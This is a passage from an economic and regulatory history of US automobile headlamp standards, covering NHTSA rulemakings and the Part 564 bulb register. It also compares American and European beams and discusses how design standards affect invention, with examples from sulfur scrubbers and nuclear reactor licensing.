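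At first only one bulb was legal, the one Ford had planned to use. Ford's first supplier of it was GTE Sylvania. A French laboratory asked whether a European-type lamp with a glass lens and a metal reflector could qualify. Frank Berndt, NHTSA's chief counsel, replied in *FMVSS Interpretation* (1983) that it could if its lens and reflector were bonded together, it used Ford's bulb, and it passed the American tests of the beam and of resistance to the environment. The manufacturer would then certify the lamp itself, without seeking NHTSA's approval.

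The German lamp maker Hella wanted to sell replaceable-bulb lamps in the same sizes as the six standard sealed beams, so that owners of existing cars could fit them. Berndt (1984), in *FMVSS Interpretation*, said this was permissible for cars with two headlamps but not for cars with four, because the amendment covered only two-lamp systems. Hella's smaller lamps were unlawful because NHTSA had not yet written a rule for four lamps with replaceable bulbs, not because of their shape.

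Volkswagen had asked for such a rule soon after the 1983 amendment, and NHTSA had turned it down. The Federal Register (1985) gives the agency's reasons. NHTSA wanted to consider whether all four lamps should be lit on the upper beam, as the existing rules required, and whether the front corners of the car would be marked clearly enough if only two were lit. It also worried that several filaments burning at once might produce too much light, and that mechanics might be unable to aim both beams correctly.

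GM then petitioned for a similar system of two lamps, each with two of the standard bulbs. It argued that one bulb with two filaments required a taller lamp, because the filaments could not both be at the focal point. With a separate bulb for each beam, the lamp could be lower, the light might be better directed and the hood could slope down further. NHTSA granted this petition, published a proposal covering both GM's and Volkswagen's systems in December 1984, and adopted it on May 22, 1985.

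In both systems, each bulb contained two filaments but used only one. If the lower-beam filament burned out on the road, the driver could swap that bulb with the upper-beam bulb beside it and get the lower beam back immediately.

NHTSA added further bulbs to Standard 108 one at a time, labeling them HB1 to HB5. Each required a full rulemaking, with a published proposal and a period for public comment. According to NHTSA's *Replaceable Light Source Information* (1995), Ford's petitions led to HB1 and HB5, Volkswagen's to HB2, and GM's to HB3 and HB4. All three carmakers had an immediate use for the bulbs they proposed. NHTSA described the process as time-consuming and too inflexible for makers who needed to know when they could introduce a new light source.

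### The Part 564 register

In the late 1980s NHTSA decided to replace these rulemakings with a register of bulbs, which it established on January 12, 1993 in a regulation called Part 564. NHTSA was then conducting a rulemaking for a sixth bulb, HB6. Two months later it dropped the rulemaking and put the bulb's specifications in the register.

After some changes in 1995, the process for an ordinary bulb worked as follows:

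1. A company that makes bulbs, headlamps or cars files the bulb's specifications at least 60 days before it begins to make the bulb or use it in its products. The filing covers the position of the filament, the dimensions that other makers need to produce a matching bulb, its power and light output, and its markings.
2. NHTSA tells the company within 30 days of receiving the filing whether it has accepted it.
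3. NHTSA refuses the filing if information is missing or if the new bulb is interchangeable with one already on file.
4. If NHTSA accepts the filing, it puts the specifications in a public docket, where makers of replacement bulbs can use them.
5. The headlamp that uses the bulb must still meet the performance requirements of Standard 108, and its maker certifies that it does.

Under Part 564, a new kind of bulb must have a base that does not fit existing sockets. This protects the beam, which a misplaced filament can spoil, as it could before sealed-beam headlamps.

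This safeguard hindered some improvements to existing bulbs. Under the first version of Part 564, a company could not change specifications once NHTSA had accepted them. The American Automobile Manufacturers Association pointed out that if an improvement altered the filed specifications, the maker would have to register the result as a new bulb with a different fitting. The new bulb would not fit existing cars, and the register would fill up with outdated or mistaken designs. Ford supported the complaint. NHTSA replied that some improvements needed no change to the specifications, and gave the example of longer-life HB1 bulbs already on sale.

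NHTSA nevertheless changed the rule in March 1995. A company can now ask to modify a bulb if it gives reasons to believe that the new version will not make a complying headlamp fail the standard. The agency may ask for public comment before it decides, and the original bulb remains legal. The amendment also allowed carmakers and headlamp makers to file specifications. The first version of the rule had allowed only bulb manufacturers to do this, even though carmakers had requested all five HB bulbs.

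The register combined a design standard with an easy way to add designs. Each bulb's dimensions were fixed as strictly as those of the old sealed beam, but a company with a new bulb no longer had to persuade NHTSA to amend Standard 108. It only had to show that its filing was complete and its bulb was distinct. The agency still uses this system. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Revives Rules for Car Bulb Size Reporting* (2026) summarizes an April 2026 notice on the filings, which are still due 60 days before production.

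With Part 564, NHTSA also abandoned the premise it had defended against Chrysler, which was that it needed to limit the number of lamp types so that shops could stock them all, as it had told the industry in 1973. The register has no limit on the number of bulb types, and NHTSA relies on published specifications to encourage a supply of replacements. Bulbs are smaller than sealed beams, so a wide range is easier to stock, but the change also suggests that the earlier limit was stricter than drivers' safety required.

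### Discharge lamps and the H1 bulb

A discharge lamp produces light from an electric arc in a small capsule of gas, rather than from a filament. An electronic unit called a ballast supplies the high voltage it needs. NHTSA admitted these lamps around 1992, but only as one-piece units. NHTSA's *Replaceable Light Source Information; Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (1995) explains that the agency "did not know how to define" them as replaceable light sources. Modifying the definition of a one-piece lamp was the quickest way to allow them. An owner with a cracked lens therefore had to buy a new lens, reflector, capsule and ballast together.

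In April 1994 NHTSA asked for comments on new lighting technologies. Ford, GM and the insurer State Farm were among those who wanted discharge lamps to have replaceable parts. General Electric thought it was too early. It argued that the capsule and ballast depended on each other in complicated ways, and that nobody could specify them separately until the industry had agreed on what the whole system should do. But Ford submitted draft amendments, and NHTSA based much of its proposal on them.

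The agency solved the problem of definition by redefining "filament" to cover a heated wire, a glowing gas or any part of another energy source that gives off visible light. This defined the component by what it does, and left room for light sources that nobody had yet proposed.

Discharge lamps also weakened the case for standard parts. NHTSA believed that ordinary headlamp bulbs lasted 300 to 500 hours in laboratory tests, while makers designed discharge lamps to last at least 2,000 hours, which might be the life of the car. Since owners would rarely need a replacement, NHTSA allowed makers of long-lived bulbs to file fewer dimensions and keep some details of the ballast private. The Japanese lamp maker Koito objected that rating the bulb alone would mean little, because its life depended on the ballast. NHTSA then required a rating for the bulb and ballast together.

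The final rule, in NHTSA's *Replaceable Light Source Information; Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (1996), took effect on June 6, 1996. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety opposed it because discharge lamps were expensive to replace. NHTSA replied that the lamps were already legal in one-piece form and that separate parts would make repairs cheaper. The agency left the choice between expensive and cheap headlamps to the market.

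Other features of the old lamp also became optional in these years. The German company Robert Bosch petitioned for headlamps with replaceable lenses, and NHTSA requested comments in August 1993 and then issued a formal proposal (NHTSA, 1994). NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Lamps, Reflective Devices and Associated Equipment* (1995) allowed replaceable lenses on headlamps that had built-in aiming devices and passed tougher environmental tests. Sealed beams had to have aiming pads in one of four standard patterns (Federal Register, 1996), and the 1983 amendment had also required pads on replaceable-bulb lamps. In March 1997, the Federal Register (1997) set out how mechanics could aim suitable headlamps by looking at the beam or using an optical device.

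The dates allow a rough comparison of how long NHTSA took once a change was formally under discussion.

| Change | Starting point | Final rule | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangular sealed beam | GM's petition, late 1972 | November 1973 | About a year |
| Replaceable bulb | Ford's petition, 1981 | June 1983 | About two years |
| Four lamps, or two bulbs in each lamp | Volkswagen's petition, after June 1983 | May 1985 | Less than two years |
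| Replaceable lens | NHTSA's request for comments, August 1993 | November 1995 | Just over two years |
| Discharge lamp with replaceable parts | NHTSA's request for comments, April 1994 | May 1996 | About two years |

These are not long periods for a safety regulator, and the larger delays came earlier. European drivers had used rectangular lamps for ten years before NHTSA proposed to allow one, and halogen headlamps for 16 years before they became legal in the United States. A design standard can delay a new device even if the agency handles petitions promptly, because someone must first think it worthwhile to develop a product that is illegal to sell and then ask for permission. The successful petitions for new lamps and bulbs came from large carmakers, which could spread the cost of doing this over many vehicles.

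The H1 bulb took the longest to gain American approval. European manufacturers introduced it in 1962 as the first halogen bulb for car headlamps, but American regulators reportedly did not approve it until 1997. Bulbs for the two markets differed little physically. The H1 is tested at 13.2 volts under European rules and 12.8 under American rules, and most manufacturers make one 12-volt bulb that satisfies both.

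The law can explain most of those 35 years. Until 1983 Standard 108 excluded every replaceable headlamp bulb, and for the next ten years each new type needed its own rulemaking. From 1993, however, a bulb maker could have filed the H1's specifications and received an answer in 30 days, so the last four years of delay probably had a commercial cause. By then carmakers had designed their American headlamps around the HB bulbs, and filing was of little use until a company planned to sell a car with an H1 in the United States.

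## What the sealed-beam requirement cost and what it saved

American carmakers had to choose among a few standard lamps, while European ones could use a headlamp of any size or shape if its beam passed the tests. Rectangular lamps appeared on German Fords and on the Citroën Ami 6 in the early 1960s, and the halogen H1 bulb followed in 1962. These dates suggest that the sealed-beam requirement held back American headlamps, but they overstate its effect. Europe had design standards too, and the United States also limited high-beam brightness, which would have held back new lamps even without the sealed-beam requirement.

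### How Europe regulated headlamps

A European lamp maker could shape the lens and reflector freely but had to use an approved type of bulb with fixed dimensions. Europe also needed new rules for a new light source. When halogen bulbs came on the market, according to Targosiński, regulators added regulations much like the old ones but with more measuring points. Laboratories also tested lamps at a standard total light output of 750 lumens, adjusting the voltage to reach it (Sivak and Flannagan, 1993, *Partial Harmonization of International Standards for Low-Beam Headlighting Patterns*).

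Europe therefore already had roughly the arrangement that NHTSA adopted in 1983, in which manufacturers could design their own lamps but had to use a standard bulb. The US sealed-beam rule and the European rules both contained a design standard, but the European one fixed only the bulb rather than the whole lamp, which left manufacturers more freedom in the optics.

Some manufacturers chose sealed beams even where no law required them. Seven-inch sealed beams were common in Britain, Australia, Japan and Sweden. Commercial Motor's *Use Your Heads* reported that in 1961 the British firm Lucas was gradually replacing its metal-backed lamps with all-glass sealed beams, mainly because it could position the filaments much more accurately in them. Many American cars would probably have had sealed beams in the early 1960s whatever the rule had been.

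### The limit on high beams

The candela is the unit of luminous intensity, which is the strength of a light in a particular direction. A candle produces about one candela, and a headlamp reaches tens of thousands by concentrating its light into a narrow beam. The light that falls on an object is its illuminance, measured in lux, and it shrinks with the square of the distance:

illuminance in lux = intensity in candelas ÷ (distance in meters)²

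A beam of 75,000 candelas puts 7.5 lux on a pedestrian 100 meters away, and about 1.9 lux on one 200 meters away.

For most of the sealed-beam period, the US limited high beams to 37,500 candelas on each side of the car, while Europe allowed 140,000. The American limit was a performance requirement, so it would also have applied to lamps with replaceable bulbs.

Reidy and Northrop's 1977 report for NHTSA, *Final Design and Implementation Plan for Evaluating the Effectiveness of FMVSS 108*, dates the first increase in the high-beam intensity limit to November 1976. NHTSA then allowed 75,000 candelas a side, but only from a new, larger rectangular sealed beam. The limit for other lamps rose in 1978. Carmakers had wanted the larger lamp, but according to Reidy and Northrop, a heavier filament or a halogen source in an existing lamp could have provided the extra light. American high beams were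 therefore dim because of the intensity limit, not the sealed construction.

The intensity limit also removed one reason to use halogen light, its greater brightness. NHTSA wrote in its 2001 notice on glare that the first American halogen lamps, in 1979, were generally no brighter than the old ones. Carmakers wanted them because they used about two-thirds as much energy. That saving would have been possible under the old limit, so the limit alone can't explain why halogen arrived 17 years later than in Europe. Cheap fuel may have given carmakers little reason to ask for it before the 1970s. Halogen lamps spread quickly once they were legal, and most new vehicles had them by about 1985.

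American drivers lost less from the limit than the difference in candelas suggests. If a driver needs a fixed amount of light on an object to see it, seeing distance grows only with the square root of intensity. Doubling the intensity therefore adds at most 41 percent, and Reidy and Northrop expected a gain of 20 to 40 percent. In field experiments on a straight road, a European halogen high beam let drivers see a gray object only about 15 percent farther away than an American sealed beam did, and in sharp curves the difference was negligible. Drivers also used their high beams for only about 5 percent of night driving.

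Brighter beams also bother oncoming drivers. Mortimer's *Field and Computer-Simulated Evaluation of Head Lamp Beams* describes a test in which researchers drove a car with various headlamps on public roads and counted how many oncoming drivers flashed their lights in protest. About 18 percent flashed at an American high beam, and about 92 percent at a European halogen high beam.

NHTSA kept the limit of 75,000 candelas a side long after it stopped requiring sealed beams. In 1996 it refused Bosch's petition to raise the limit to 140,000 (NHTSA, 1996). Research available by 2000 generally favored the higher figure, although some relevant data were missing. In 2004 the SAE's lighting committee and a European working party asked again, as part of a request for optional beam patterns closer to Europe's (NHTSA, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 108*, 2009). NHTSA refused in 2009 because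 the petitioners had not proven a safety benefit, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NHTSA Denies Petition Seeking Doubly Powerful High Beams* (2009). The agency added that it was studying many possible changes to the standard, which was still based on sealed-beam technology.

American drivers therefore waited for different features for different reasons:

| Feature available in Europe | Main American obstacle | Kind of requirement | Outcome |
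|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangular lamp | Fixed dimensions | Design | NHTSA allowed one size from 1974 |
| Halogen light | Intensity limit, and perhaps weak demand | Partly performance | Sealed halogen lamps appeared on 1979 models |
| Free lamp shape with a replaceable bulb | Sealed construction | Design | NHTSA allowed it in 1983 |
| High beam of 140,000 candelas a side | Intensity limit | Performance | NHTSA refused it in 1996 and 2009 |

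### Low beams compared

Drivers do most of their night driving on low beams, so a difference there would matter more. Every low beam has to light the road without dazzling oncoming drivers, and American and European engineers made different compromises. According to Mortimer's *Headlamp Performance Factors Affecting the Visibility of Older Drivers in Night Driving*, the European lamp uses a small shield to block light that would reflect upward. This gives the beam a sharp upper edge and typically limits it to about 400 candelas at the level of oncoming drivers' eyes. The American beam fades more gradually. It sends about twice as much light into oncoming drivers' eyes, but also lights the roadside and overhead signs better.

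Researchers at the University of Michigan compared the two in the 1970s. In the field tests that Mortimer describes, two cars drove toward each other on a straight, flat road. Each had a front panel that could hold 14 headlamps, so the researchers could switch between beams by remote control. Drivers pressed a button as soon as they could tell which way a target on or beside the road was facing, and the equipment recorded their distance from the target. The researchers used these distances to check a computer model that could simulate many more encounters between cars.

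Mortimer and Becker (1974), in *Computer Simulation Evaluation of Current U.S. and European Headlamp Meeting Beams*, concluded that the differences between American and European low beams mattered little in practice. Mortimer later reviewed numerous tests and reached much the same view. The American beam gave a better view of the lane ahead and the right side of the road, and the European beam gave a slightly better view of the left, but the differences were generally small, at least with well-aimed lamps on dry roads.

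Poor aim could reverse the advantage on glare. Mortimer's simulation gave these intensities toward an oncoming driver 1,200 feet away:

| Low beam | Aimed correctly | Aimed one degree too high |
|---|---|---|
| European | 714 candelas | 12,716 candelas |
| American | 2,204 candelas | 8,588 candelas |

An error in aiming the lamps could matter as much as the choice between the American and European standards. The European beam produced about a third as much glare as the American beam when the lamps were aimed correctly, but about 50 percent more when they were aimed slightly too high. Aim also affected how far drivers could see. When the Michigan team repeated its field test a year later at another site, with the same type of low beam, seeing distances were 10 to 15 percent longer. Mortimer thought the main cause was probably a difference of about half a degree in aim.

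Sivak and Flannagan also reported that each beam was better in certain traffic conditions and neither appeared superior overall. They surveyed 119 experts, analyzed 150 production low beams and reviewed research on visibility. They calculated from the visibility evidence alone that the light on objects drivers need to see should be more than ten times as strong as the light from existing lamps. Both systems fell far short because so much light would be hard to produce without dazzling people.

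A third beam might have helped more than a switch to European lamps. *Evaluation of Meeting Beams of Two- and Three-Beam Headlighting Systems* (Mortimer and Olson, 1977) found that a "mid beam" for meeting other cars on rural roads let drivers see targets at the right edge of the lane up to 30 percent farther away than with either the US or the European low beam. NHTSA studied three-beam systems in the 1970s but found the results discouraging, because a driver choosing quickly among three beams might pick the wrong one.

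These comparisons make it unlikely that the sealed-beam requirement greatly reduced how far Americans could see on low beams. They don't isolate the effect of sealing, however, because the two sets of rules also required different beam patterns.

### Glare from later lamps

Some evidence suggests that newer lamps made driving less comfortable for people in low cars. NHTSA's 2001 notice reports measurements that the chairman of an SAE task force discussed at a 1999 meeting. Sealed beams and early replaceable-bulb lamps, whose filaments ran across the lamp, had historically put three to six lux on drivers' side mirrors. Later bulbs, whose filaments ran from front to back, put over 50 lux there when the headlamps were 12 inches above the mirror.

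Mortimer says an outside mirror reflects about 55 percent of the light, so 50 lux at the mirror would mean about 27 lux at the driver's eyes. Research that Mortimer cites recommended no more than six lux at the eyes for short periods and three for longer ones. The older lamps would have stayed close to or below the three-lux limit.

But the 50-lux figure is weak evidence against ending the sealed-beam requirement. Readers of NHTSA's notice did not have the underlying data, and the notice gives no distance between the vehicles. The figure also combines the effects of a new filament position and a large height difference. Such height differences were becoming more common as Americans bought more pickups and sport utility vehicles. The three-to-six-lux range includes some lamps with replaceable bulbs, so sealing alone can't account for it.

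*Field measurements of direct and rearview-mirror glare from low-beam headlamps* (2002) reports measurements of 22 vehicles at night in 12 common situations. The highest median was 3.4 lux, at the driver's-side mirror of a car 25 meters ahead and one lane to the right. That is within the old sealed-beam range, so 50 lux was probably an unusually bad case. But the most glaring vehicle produced between five and 36 times as much light at the measuring point as the least glaring, depending on the situation.

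NHTSA told Congress in a later report that it was hard to blame any one change for the public's complaints. It listed several that had happened over the same period, including brighter and smaller lamps, bluish light, taller vehicles, varying aim, more fog lamps and an aging population. Novelty may also have contributed to the complaints. Drivers complained about the whiter light of halogen headlamps when the lamps first appeared in 1979, but soon stopped.

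### Crash evidence

None of these studies isolates the effect of the sealed-beam requirement on deaths, so they cannot show how many it caused or prevented. Mortimer wrote in the 1970s that analyses of accident data had been inconclusive even about the role of headlamps in general. When Reidy and Northrop planned a study of the brighter high beams in 1977, nobody had analyzed accident data on them. Their full plan, which also covered side marker lamps, would have taken about four years and cost about $557,000.

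Headlight glare appears to have been a factor in only a small share of recorded crashes. Investigators in an Indiana University study cited by Mortimer named it as a possible factor in 0.5 percent of accidents, or about 2.3 percent of those in darkness. Reidy and Northrop put the figure for night accidents at up to 4 percent. Investigators may miss cases, however, because glare leaves no trace at the scene and a tired or dazzled driver may not mention it.

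A study of the requirement itself would also have trouble finding a fair comparison. Nearly every new American car got the sealed beam at about the same time, which left few similar cars without it. European countries had different roads and speeds. Drunk driving is more common at night, so a change in drinking habits could be mistaken for an effect of the lamps.

### Spares, reflectors and aim

The benefits are easier to identify. Sealed beams were cheap and easy to find, and each replacement renewed the lens and reflector along with the filament. Classic Cars Today Online, a hobby site, says that replacing a later one-piece lens and reflector assembly involves "considerable expense", though it gives no price. Owners of these later lamps usually need to replace only the bulb. The sealed beam was therefore a better bargain when the lens had cracked or the reflector had aged than when only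 the filament had burned out.

Interchangeable lamps didn't always perform identically. After NHTSA raised the intensity limit, a new lamp could be much brighter than the one on the other side of the car. In reply to a 1978 letter from Ichikoh, a Japanese lamp maker, NHTSA said it might advise owners to replace headlamps in pairs. It did not plan to require a mark on the lens showing the lamp's intensity, though a European regulation required one.

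Easier aiming was also valuable, because a small error greatly affects both glare and seeing distance. But the sharp edge of the European beam made it easier to aim by eye, and replaceable-bulb lamps could have aiming pads too. Both easy aiming and a closed reflector were possible without making owners replace the entire lamp.

Drivers might have had much of the saving on spares without the requirement, because carmakers in Canada fitted the same lamps voluntarily. The requirement did guarantee that no carmaker would switch to a nonstandard lamp that its customers would find hard to replace.

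The requirement may also have kept stylists from putting appearance before lighting. After the 1983 change, Mortimer warned that manufacturers with complete freedom over headlamp size and shape might improve styling and reduce air resistance at the expense of visibility. Mortimer thought the move toward lower headlamps and replaceable bulbs, among other recent changes, was already making night driving worse.

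### Was a better choice known at the time?

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, critics of lock-in theory, would call a technology a mistake only if people at the time knew of a better one that was worth the cost of switching. This test needs adjusting for a legal requirement, because a market moves to a new technology only if users pay to switch, while a regulator can permit a new lamp without making anyone buy it. The main drawback of permitting it is then the trouble it causes other people, such as extra glare or too many types of lamp for shops to stock.

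The sealed-beam requirement was easy to justify in 1940, because the known alternative was the older lamp with separate parts, whose faults the sealed beam had fixed. Officials could easily have added an expiry date or a way to approve other designs, but this would have made no difference until a serious rival appeared.

The H1 bulb, available by 1962, offered more light for the same power. But it was new, and the American limit on high beams would have kept drivers from getting much of the extra brightness. Lucas, which was free to use replaceable bulbs, had recently been moving toward sealed beams for the sake of accuracy. Switching the whole country to the H1 would have required new lamp housings, spares and aiming methods for an uncertain gain. Letting a few carmakers try it would have been reasonable, but given what people knew then, keeping the sealed beam as the normal lamp was not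 clearly a mistake.

The requirement was harder to justify by 1975, when the Sixth Circuit upheld NHTSA's restrictions on rectangular lamps. Europeans had used halogen bulbs for 13 years, and NHTSA had already conceded that it had no evidence in favor of round lamps. It had also earlier proposed a high-beam limit of about 200,000 candelas. The Michigan researchers had found little practical difference between US and European low beams, so Americans could expect European lamps to make little difference to safety. Fuel prices had risen, which made smoother car fronts and lamps that used less power more valuable. The remaining concern was spare parts, which European rules already addressed by standardizing bulbs.

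NHTSA adopted that answer eight years later. The sealed-only requirement therefore fails the test by 1975, because a better rule was known and would have cost little. The delay wasted a modest amount of fuel. The new lamps were later expected to save 22 million gallons a year, only about 0.02 percent of what American road vehicles burned in the mid-1970s. Foreign carmakers also paid to redesign their cars for American lamps. Sivak and Flannagan point out that redesign, new tools and testing cost about the same however many cars a company exports, so the smallest exporters paid the most per car.

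## How design rules affect invention in other industries

The record of American headlamps does not include lamps that nobody developed because they would have been illegal to sell. Losing such inventions may be the greatest harm a design standard does. To estimate that harm, it helps to look at what an inventor can expect to earn under a design standard and at what inventors in other industries did before and after the rules changed.

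### What an invention is worth before approval

Suppose an invention would be worth 100 to its owner if sales could begin today, but a design standard excludes it. The regulator has even odds of approving it and will take four years to decide. The owner discounts future income at 10 percent a year, so 110 next year counts the same as 100 now. Then

expected value = p × s × V ÷ (1 + r)^T

Here V is the value with immediate sales, p is the chance of approval, r is the yearly discount rate, T is the wait in years, and s is the share of the value that the inventor keeps if rivals may use the approval too. If V is 100, p is 0.5, r is 10% and T is 4, an inventor who keeps all the value can expect 0.5 × 100 ÷ 1.1⁴, or about 34. A firm that would have spent up to 100 on development will now spend at most about 34 minus the cost of the application.

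| Chance of approval | Wait | Inventor's share | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | None | All | 100 |
| Certain | 4 years | All | 68 |
| Even odds | None | All | 50 |
| Even odds | 4 years | All | 34 |
| Even odds | 4 years | Half | 17 |
| 90% | 60 days | All | 89 |

In this example, the odds of approval matter more than the wait. A 50 percent chance of approval halves the invention's expected value, while a delay discounted at 10 percent a year would have to last more than seven years to do the same. A slow but predictable agency may therefore discourage less invention than a fast, unpredictable one. Waiting reduces the value further when the invention is patented, because part of the patent term can run out during the review. If the invention would earn a steady income over a 20-year patent and nothing afterward, a four-year wait reduces the 34 to about 31.

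Rivals can often use an approval that one company obtains, because an amendment to a public rule usually applies to everyone. When NHTSA accepted General Motors' rectangular lamp, any carmaker could fit one of that size. A patent may stop rivals from copying a particular device, but not from selling a different device that the same amendment allows. Cabral and Salant (2007), in *Evolving Technologies and Standardization*, found a similar problem in a model of companies that both do research and agree on standards. In the model, early standardization led firms to rely on each other's research, which significantly weakened their incentive to pay for their own.

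The formula applies only to inventions that need permission. An improvement that fits the existing design can go on sale immediately. Suppose a firm can spend the same budget on a new kind of device worth 100 or a refinement worth 40. Under a design standard, the refinement is the better choice, because the formula reduces the new device's value to 34. *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* (Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019) points out that a design standard also guarantees a market for the required device. Making that device more cheaply can therefore be very profitable. So design standards may change the direction of research without reducing the amount.

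In *Role of Technology Standards in Product Innovation*, Foucart and Li studied British manufacturers over seven years and found that firms using technology standards made more incremental improvements but had less incentive to develop radically new products. This is only indirect evidence about legal requirements, since companies adopt many technology standards by choice.

### When economists favor a design standard

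*Performance VS Design Standards* (Hemenway, 1980) was an early economic comparison of the two approaches, sponsored by the National Bureau of Standards, a US government laboratory. Federal agencies already agreed that performance standards were generally better, and Hemenway tried to explain why they did not use them more often. Part of the difficulty was testing. As Montgomery and colleagues summarize the report, a good test is harder to write if it depends on subjective judgment, if controlled trials are expensive or if a simulation poorly represents real conditions.

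Later theory made the preference for performance standards over design standards less certain. Besanko (1987), in *Performance versus Design Standards in the Regulation of Pollution*, compared the two in an industry with only a few competing firms and found that neither was always better for society. Requate (2005) surveyed research on how environmental policies affect invention and concluded that the policies cannot be clearly ranked when markets are imperfect.

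*Performance, Process, and Design Standards in Environmental Regulation* (Hueth and Melkonyan, 2003) shows how a firm's limited wealth can weaken a performance standard. Suppose an accident would cost society 1,000, but the firm responsible owns only 100. A precaution that costs 5 and cuts the chance of the accident by one percentage point saves society 10 on average, but it saves the firm at most 1, because the firm cannot pay more than it owns. The firm will skip the precaution even if the regulator can measure the result perfectly. Hueth and Melkonyan conclude that a design standard is efficient if results are expensive to measure and the regulator knows nearly as much as the firm about the available technologies.

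Their model, though, has a fixed list of technologies and no invention, so it leaves out the loss in the worked example, which grows with the number of better devices still to be found. A regulator may be right to choose a design standard on today's facts and still discourage research into better devices.

### Sulfur scrubbers at power plants

American rules on sulfur dioxide provide some of the best evidence. Power plants emit the gas when they burn coal that contains sulfur. They can reduce their emissions by switching to coal with less sulfur or by installing a scrubber, which removes the gas from the exhaust.

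Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977 to make most new coal plants remove 90 percent of the sulfur dioxide from their exhaust. Plants with very low emissions had to remove only 70 percent. A plant could not meet these percentages just by switching to lower-sulfur coal, so the law in effect required scrubbers, even though the percentages look like a performance standard. Its purpose was to protect the jobs of miners in states with high-sulfur coal.

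In 1990 Congress repealed the percentage requirement and created a market in pollution permits. From 1995 the dirtiest plants needed a permit for every ton they emitted. They could sell any permits they didn't use, so a plant with a better scrubber now had more to sell.

*Pollution control innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (Popp 2003) used this change to compare the inventions made under each system. The working paper of the same title (Popp 2001) combined patents with federal survey data on 180 scrubbers that plants brought into service between 1973 and 1997, excluding those that removed 50 percent of the gas or less.

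| Rules that applied to the scrubber | Scrubbers | Removed exactly 90% | Removed 95% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| No federal rule for new plants | 33 | 6% | 6% |
| 1970 Act | 80 | 29% | 8% |
| 1977 amendments | 41 | 44% | 17% |
| 1990 amendments | 26 | 12% | 73% |

The average efficiency of new scrubbers rose during the 1970s, stayed almost flat under the 1977 requirement and rose again after 1990. To find out whether inventions explained this, Popp estimated how much useful knowledge was available each year from past patents. A new patent takes time to influence equipment and eventually becomes obsolete, so Popp gave each one a weight that depended on its age, s, in years:

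weight = e^(−0.1s) × (1 − e^(−0.25(s+1)))

The weight peaks after four years. Popp then estimated how this stock of knowledge affected the efficiency and running costs of scrubbers. He controlled for coal prices and regulations when estimating efficiency, and for each scrubber's characteristics when estimating running costs.

Patents from before 1990 had almost no effect on scrubber efficiency. Four years after it was granted, the average one had raised the share of gas that a new scrubber removed by 0.0003 percentage points. The average patent from the 1990s raised it by 0.024 points, and a year's worth of them raised it by about 1.6 points.

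The earlier patents did make scrubbers cheaper to run. After four years, each patent saved an average scrubber about $4,100 a year, compared with running costs of about $3 million. Popp estimated that a single patent would save the industry about $6 million over the life of its scrubbers, while the average American patent cost about $1.5 million in research. Inventors obtained slightly more patents a year under the 1977 rule than they did after 1990. Under that rule they concentrated on making the required device cheaper, which is roughly what we would expect from the worked example.

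The older patents had almost no effect on efficiency even when Popp assumed that a patent has its greatest effect after 17 years, so that inventions from the late 1970s would matter most in the mid-1990s. He made this assumption to test whether the older patents might have improved efficiency if plants had had a reason to use them.

Other objections are harder to answer. Only 26 scrubbers fell under the 1990 rules, and plants installed them within eight years, so the effect of new patents is difficult to separate from that of other changes in that period. After 1990, plants could also choose whether to install a scrubber, and many switched to low-sulfur coal, which railroad deregulation had made cheaper to ship. The plants that still bought scrubbers may have been those with the most to gain from efficient models.

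The study also compares the scrubber requirement with a permit market, not with an ordinary performance standard. A fixed emissions limit would have let plants choose their method but not paid them to do better than the limit. The fixed target probably contributed as much as the required device to the bunching at exactly 90 percent. Popp's results are therefore good evidence that rules influence what inventors work on, but weaker evidence about how much of the effect came from the design requirement.

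### Spreading a good device quickly

A design requirement can also bring a useful device into general use much faster than buyers would on their own. Of the 80 scrubbers in Popp's sample that plants installed under the 1970 Clean Air Act, seven removed less than 70 percent of the sulfur dioxide, while none of the 41 installed under the 1977 amendments did.

The 1977 rule probably also led plants to install more scrubbers than they would have chosen. Popp cites an estimate that in 1995, under the permit system, only about 45 percent of the reduction in sulfur dioxide came from scrubbing and the rest came from switching fuels. Scrubbers are therefore a mixed example of success, because some plants could have achieved the same reduction more cheaply with different coal.

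The third brake light is a clearer example. Standard 108 required new cars to have it, mounted high in the center at the back, from the 1986 model year. Kahane and Hertz (1998), in a study for NHTSA, estimated that it reduced how often cars were hit from behind by about 4 percent in the long run. Much of that benefit goes to the people in the car behind, so buyers might have been slow to pay for the lamp. The requirement excluded very little, because the lamp was added to the existing brake lights. The sealed-beam rule had spread a good lamp about as quickly, but it also banned the alternatives.

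Strict rules in one country can help inventors in another. Popp (2004), in *International Innovation and Diffusion of Air Pollution Control Technologies*, studied the United States, Japan and Germany and found that American patents for controlling nitrogen oxides, another pollutant from power plants, drew heavily on earlier foreign patents. This suggests that American inventors built on advances from countries that had adopted strict rules sooner. But utilities in countries that regulated later still bought their equipment from domestic firms, and those countries produced their own inventions. A country that bans a device may therefore be able to learn from progress abroad, but it will probably need further work at home before it can use the device.

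### Nuclear licensing and Part 53

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) developed its older licensing rules, Parts 50 and 52, for light-water reactors, as Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* explains. These reactors cool their fuel with ordinary water, and all US commercial reactors today are of this type.

Section 50.46 of Part 50 combines a performance requirement with assumptions about design. The NRC wrote it for light-water reactors whose fuel consists of uranium oxide pellets inside metal tubes. If the reactor loses its cooling water, the calculated temperature of the tubes must not exceed 2,200°F. That limit is a performance standard, but the section also named the tube alloys, zircaloy and ZIRLO, so utilities that wanted to use a newer alloy called M5 had to apply for exemptions. The limit cannot apply to some molten salt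 reactors, because their fuel is dissolved in the coolant and there are no tubes.

The older rules didn't forbid other types of reactor. A gas-cooled reactor operated at Fort St. Vrain in Colorado until 1989, and in December 2023 the NRC approved construction of Hermes, a test reactor cooled by molten salt. But a developer with an unusual design had to work out which requirements applied and ask for exemptions from the rest. In the formula, this means a longer wait, a higher application cost and perhaps lower odds.

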